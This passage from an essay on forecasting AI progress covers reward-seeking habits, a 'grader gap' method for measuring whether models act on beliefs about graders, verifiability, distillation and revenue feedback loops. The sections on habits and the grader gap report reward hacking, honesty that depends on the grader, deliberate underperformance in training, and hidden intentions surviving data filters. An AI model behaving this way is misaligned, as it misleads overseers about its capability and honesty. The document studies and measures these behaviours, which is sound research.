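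A simple model shows when such a habit could spread. Suppose one answer in 1,000 shows the habit at first, and answers with the habit earn 0.2 more reward on average than ordinary attempts at the task. As in the strategy model, training raises the logarithm of the habit's odds at a rate equal to this advantage. But the policy also gets better at the task itself, which shrinks the advantage by 10 per cent per unit of training. Over a long run in one environment (a set of tasks with its own grader), the log odds rise by a total of 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

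If the policy trains in several environments and the habit carries over fully between them, each one adds another 2. Task skills, by assumption, help only in the environment that taught them. The habit then ends up in this share of answers:

| Environments | Odds multiplied by | Final share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 5% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 75% |

A wider range of training tasks can therefore turn a rare habit into the usual approach. The result depends on how quickly the policy learns the tasks. If it learned them twice as fast, the habit's share with four environments would be 5 per cent instead of 75 per cent. If task skills carried over as well as the habit did, its share would stay at 0.7 per cent however many environments there were. All the numbers are invented, and real answers don't divide neatly into two kinds, but the model shows what to measure: how common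 the habit is at the start, how much extra reward it earns, and how well it carries over.

This kind of habit could mislead a forecaster who measures training response by reward. A policy that quickly works out what each new grader rewards would seem to learn every new task quickly, even if its skill at them barely improved. A model could also withhold effort during training, which would make its capability and training response look lower than they are.

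### Measure the grader gap

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable test, because a model can act on what it believes about a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead change the belief and observe the behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents claim that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in Python, while the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law prefers another. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. Then

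grader gap = rate of using the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. Both copies read about both styles, so familiarity alone shouldn't produce a gap. A model that always sided with the other authority would have a gap of −100.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

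The researchers validated the measurement on two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also judged to have learned the hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured.

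The measurement therefore seems able to detect large differences in reward-seeking. Because even the ordinary gpt-oss-120b has a gap of 33 points, a developer should compare checkpoints from the same model rather than treat any positive gap as a sign of trouble. A gap in coding style also can't be converted into points on a capability test.

A developer could adapt the method to estimate how much of a model's capability depends on what it is told about grading. The developer would tell one copy that the grader runs only the tests shown in the prompt, and the other that the grader also runs hidden tests. If the second copy solved more problems according to an independent grader, the difference would be the estimate.

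## Check for channels through developers, data and money

An objective also changes what people do. Once a developer can score a skill, it may assign more engineers to it, build thousands of practice problems and train the next model on the best answers. Customers may pay for the improvement, and the developer can use that money to buy more chips. A test that holds staff, data and compute fixed will miss these channels, most of which run from one generation of models to the next.

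### Why developers prefer tasks they can check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, whereas a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

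- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

His main explanation is that these properties allow many updates with a lot of signal in each. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

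As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he says a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. As a result, few benchmarks test AI on tasks that are hard to check.

How easy a task is to check also depends on earlier work. Competition mathematics is easy to check with an answer key, and code with thorough tests, but someone has to write the key and the tests. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) separates two obstacles. Sometimes a standard of success exists but is slow or expensive to apply, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. Money can help there, for example by paying for more experiments at once. In other cases no standard exists yet. The value of the concept of entropy, for instance, became clear only through the theories and technologies that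 later used it, so paying for more checking at the outset would not have revealed it.

### Compare domains

A census by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, shows where researchers have built improvement loops. In these loops, an AI system uses the record of its own attempts to change its data, its parameters or the software around it, then repeats the process from the changed version. The census covers 55 loops in 22 domains and groups the domains by how people check practical work in them:

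| Method of checking | Domains | Loops | Average model score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 92 |
| Simulation | 2 | 10 | 55 |
| Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| Physical experiment | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 1 | 72 |

All but two of the loops are in the first three groups. Economics has none, although a model scored 81 per cent on an economics test. Across the 17 domains with scores, those where checking is harder tended to have fewer loops, even after Tan and colleagues controlled for the scores (a partial correlation of −0.67).

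The scores are a weak control, however, because those for expert-judgement domains come mostly from multiple-choice tests, which can greatly overstate practical ability. In medicine, the best published score was 97 per cent on licensing questions but 62 per cent on simulated consultations, though the two scores came from different models. Low practical ability could therefore explain some of the missing loops. The census also counts loops, not how fast models improved, so it provides good evidence that researchers build loops where checking is easy but little evidence about whether easy checking makes training work better.

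Growth rates bear more directly on Wei's claim. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates models' time horizons, meaning how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the horizon was between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, it was about 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put it about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. That is growth of about 50% in a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months becomes eight times as long.

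The slow progress in driving fits Wei's claim, because serious failures are rare and happen on real roads. But driving differs from the other domains in many ways, and METR had to use a different method to measure it. Nearly all the other benchmarks are easy to score, so they allow little comparison between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. METR also warns that people may choose benchmarks in domains where they expect fast progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

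*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) is a useful counter-test because workers judged the AI's output on tasks from the labour market. The length of task that AI could handle doubled about every 2.7 months, close to the fastest rates METR found. Taken at face value, this result shows that progress can be fast without an automatic check.

Doubling times for time horizons are hard to compare between sets of tasks. Suppose the odds of success rise by 50 per cent in a year on two sets. In the first, making a task twice as long cuts the odds of success by 45 per cent, which is roughly METR's average for software. In the second, it cuts them by only 10 per cent. The time horizon then doubles every 18 months in the first set and every three months in the second, although models improved equally on both. For this kind of reason, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* focuses on the change in success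 rates. It estimates that the failure rate takes 2.3 to 3.1 years to halve when work is judged by the standard of an average worker.

We can also test the claim by comparing work that is easy to check with work that is hard to check in the same project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. Those papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

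The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

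Wei's claim predicts this pattern, since code can be run and tested, unlike a choice of research direction. But the evidence is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models. The results don't show whether good research judgement is harder to train or whether developers have put less work into training it.

### Separate the reward from the money behind it

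A checkable reward can raise capability in two ways:

- Checkable reward → more informative updates → higher capability.
- Checkable reward → more staff, practice problems and compute → higher capability.

Suppose models gain 12 points a year in a subject with checkable answers and 4 in one without. Developers spend four times as much on the first subject, and each doubling of spending adds 3 points a year. The extra spending accounts for 6 of the 8 points of difference, leaving 2 for the reward and any other differences. A forecaster who ignored spending would estimate the reward's effect at four or more times its true size. Neither the census nor METR's comparison records spending by domain, so they can't separate the effect of spending from that of the reward.

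The right figure depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. A team that adopts a checkable reward on a fixed budget should expect a gain of up to 2 points a year. If spending follows the reward as it did in the past, the gain could be closer to 8 points. But that pattern may change, as in Lucas's inflation example. For instance, many subjects could become checkable at once, leaving teams to compete for the same engineers.

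To measure the first path, a developer can train copies of one checkpoint on a subject that has an answer key, using the same prompts and the same number of GPU hours for each copy. Some copies get rewards based on the key, and the others get rewards from a reward model without access to the key. The difference in their performance on new problems is the direct effect of the checkable reward. To measure the second path, the developer has to let teams choose their own spending under each reward, which takes much longer.

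The developer should also check which work loses attention. If engineers move from other subjects to coding, coding scores might improve by 3 points while the average score on the other subjects ends up 2 points lower than it would have been. An evaluation of coding alone would miss this loss. Research priorities could also shift, because Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

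A company that has organised its work around a training objective may keep using that objective for later models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* makes this argument about the documents that set out how models should behave, because changing them can mean rebuilding training pipelines, renegotiating agreements between teams and risking unknown problems. If training objectives are similarly hard to change, an early choice can have a lasting effect. In the earlier calculation, a one-point gain grew to about 2.4 points only if developers used the new objective for every later model.

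### Train the next model on this one's answers

A new model usually starts with new parameters, but its training data may include answers from earlier models. Forethought describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the answers or written reasoning that succeeded, and add them to the training data for later models. A method that the old model used successfully in a quarter of its attempts can then appear in nearly every example the new model trains on. The new model may therefore start reinforcement learning with a higher success rate, so fewer of its groups of attempts will contain only wrong answers.

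How good the examples are depends on both the grader and the model. With the same symbols as before for the success rate (s) and the grader's rates of rejecting correct answers (m) and accepting wrong ones (f),

share of kept answers that are correct = s × (1 − m) ÷ [ s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f ]

The coding grader in the earlier example rejected 5 per cent of correct programs and accepted 10 per cent of wrong ones. When the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, 86 per cent of the programs the grader accepts are correct. When the model succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, 33 per cent are. The same grader can therefore be good enough for passing on an established skill but far too lenient for a new one.

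Tan and colleagues measured how much a model with 35 billion parameters improved itself without help from a stronger model. Turning its own attempts into verified training examples raised its average score on four benchmarks by 2.8 points. Updating its parameters with a separate method added 3.9 points, and editing the software around it added 6.6. Combining all three on a schedule added 10.9. For a coding task to count as verified, its tests had to pass on a reference solution and fail on one that did nothing.

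Such a system can't write correct examples of a skill that the model never shows. Tan and colleagues therefore call it a "closed amplifier" and argue that new knowledge has to come from outside sources such as documents, experiments or experts. When they repeated the full procedure without improving it, the gain fell from 4.9 points in the second round to 0.7 in the fifth. These experiments improved one model repeatedly, so they don't measure the benefit to a successor trained from scratch.

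Selecting correct answers also keeps any habits they contain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless but annoying example, which began when OpenAI trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful writing. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

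According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the responses. Use of the word rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI removed the personality and its reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but according to Engadget, OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

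The same route could pass on a more damaging habit, such as writing code that passes weak tests. Suppose 1 per cent of answers show the habit, and the grader is twice as likely to keep them as other answers. If each new model shows the habit as often as its training examples do, the share rises to 2 per cent in the next generation and 24 per cent after five generations. Mixing in other training text would slow the spread, while reinforcement learning with the same weak tests could speed it up.

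Filtering doesn't always work. Forethought cites experiments in which a model picked up another model's intentions from its answers, even after researchers had removed every answer that acted on them. In others, a favourable attitude towards a particular target got past filters designed to detect it. Forethought expects obvious, well-defined habits to be fairly easy to correct with new data, but broad goals and attitudes may be much harder.

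A developer can test this channel by training two small successor models, one on answers from a model with the old objective and the other on answers from a model with the new one. The problems, the number of answers and all other training text stay the same. Comparing the two successors after identical further training would show which skills and habits the answers passed on.

### Add the loops through revenue

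Better models can bring in revenue that pays for chips, experiments and data. Improving a model's legal advice may add nothing to the core loop, in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but it can still speed up later progress if customers pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

core loop + a × (b + c) + a × k × (d + e) > 1

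The second term covers spending on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers spending on compute for research, which leads to better algorithms. Each letter from a to e is a new elasticity:

| | Effect | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| a | Capability on revenue | Revenue has grown about threefold a year, but nobody has isolated the part due to capability |
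| b | Training compute on capability | About 6.5 in the units used for the core loop |
| c | Data on capability | No usable estimate, and very little information on spending |
| d | Compute for experiments on algorithmic improvement | Some figures on how much compute goes to experiments, but not on its share of all research spending |
| e | Compute for AI assistants on algorithmic improvement | No spending data |

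The remaining letter, k, is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, divided by 1 minus the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement. The division accounts for how past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find.

On rough numbers, these loops could be large. If revenue triples in a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points, and capability causes no more than that revenue growth, then a is at most about ln 3 ÷ 14 = 0.078. Multiplying by 6.5 gives 0.51 for the loop through training compute. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending and the return to research is 1, the third term is 0.078 × 6.5 × 2/3, or 0.34. Adding both to the calibrated core loop of 0.59 gives 1.44, with the data term set to zero.

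That total would mean self-sustaining acceleration, but it assumes that capability caused all the revenue growth. Some of that growth probably came from more people discovering existing models and from better products built around them. If capability caused less than about 48 per cent of it, the total would stay below 1. The core loop could also be weaker than 0.59. If it were 0.10, the value based on what OpenAI staff would trade for their agents, the total would be 0.95 even if capability caused all the revenue growth.

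Revenue may also be the wrong measure of what companies can spend. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors pay for most of the spending, and they may respond to a capability gain more or less strongly than customers do. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year, faster than revenue. If all companies try to buy more chips at once, prices may rise and each dollar would buy fewer chips.

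For the economy as a whole, the effect of capability on output seems much smaller so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues also left the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to work more slowly. A loop that depends on building data centres may matter little for a six-month forecast but a great deal for a five-year one.

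### Put a limit on what is missing

When forecasters can't measure a loop, they can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If the measured loops total 0.59, an omitted loop must add more than 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 to do so. For the loop through training compute, a must exceed 0.41 ÷ 6.5, or 0.063, which means one extra index point would have to raise revenue, and eventually training compute, by more than about 6.5 per cent. The rough calculation above gave up to 8 per cent, so this loop is too large to leave out safely.

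Other loops may be easier to rule out. Suppose a forecaster is confident that a 1 per cent rise in capability increases the supply of useful training data by at most 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more data raises capability by at most 0.2 per cent. The loop then adds at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than the gap of 0.41 and so can't reverse the verdict by itself. Five such loops could add 0.5, which would reverse it, so the forecaster should compare the sum of all the loops' upper limits with the gap.

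In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate how feedback loops combine. Automating all software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years in their simulation. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows why a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a modest effect outside software without considering how it combines with others.

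Omitted loops matter even when the total stays below 1. One worth 0.2 would double the eventual effect of a lasting one-point gain, from about 2.4 points to 4.8, without changing the conclusion about acceleration. Some omitted loops could also be negative. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If faster progress provokes more opposition, that loop slows later growth.

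Loops can be added together only under certain conditions. The formula above assumes that 1 per cent more revenue raises yearly additions to compute and data by 1 per cent. It also assumes that neither the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement nor the loop from revenue through training compute and data would accelerate by itself. In a more general model, the forecaster has to account for how each growing quantity affects the others.

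Suppose algorithmic efficiency and the stock of useful data both grow over time. A 1 per cent rise in either increases the yearly addition to itself by 0.5 per cent and the yearly addition to the other by 0.6 per cent. If both rise by 1 per cent, the yearly addition to each rises by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. Adding the direct effect on efficiency to the round trip through data gives only 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86, which wrongly suggests no acceleration. This sum omits the way extra data leads to still more data before it improves the algorithms. Dividing the round trip by 1 − 0.5 corrects for this and gives a total of 0.5 + 0.36 ÷ 0.5 = 1.22.

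Loops can also overlap. If AI assistants became more useful partly because companies bought more compute to run them, the 0.59 may already include some of the benefit of higher revenue. Adding a separate revenue loop would count that benefit twice. The forecaster can avoid this by first estimating the effect of better assistants while holding fixed the compute used to run them, then adding the effect of buying more compute.
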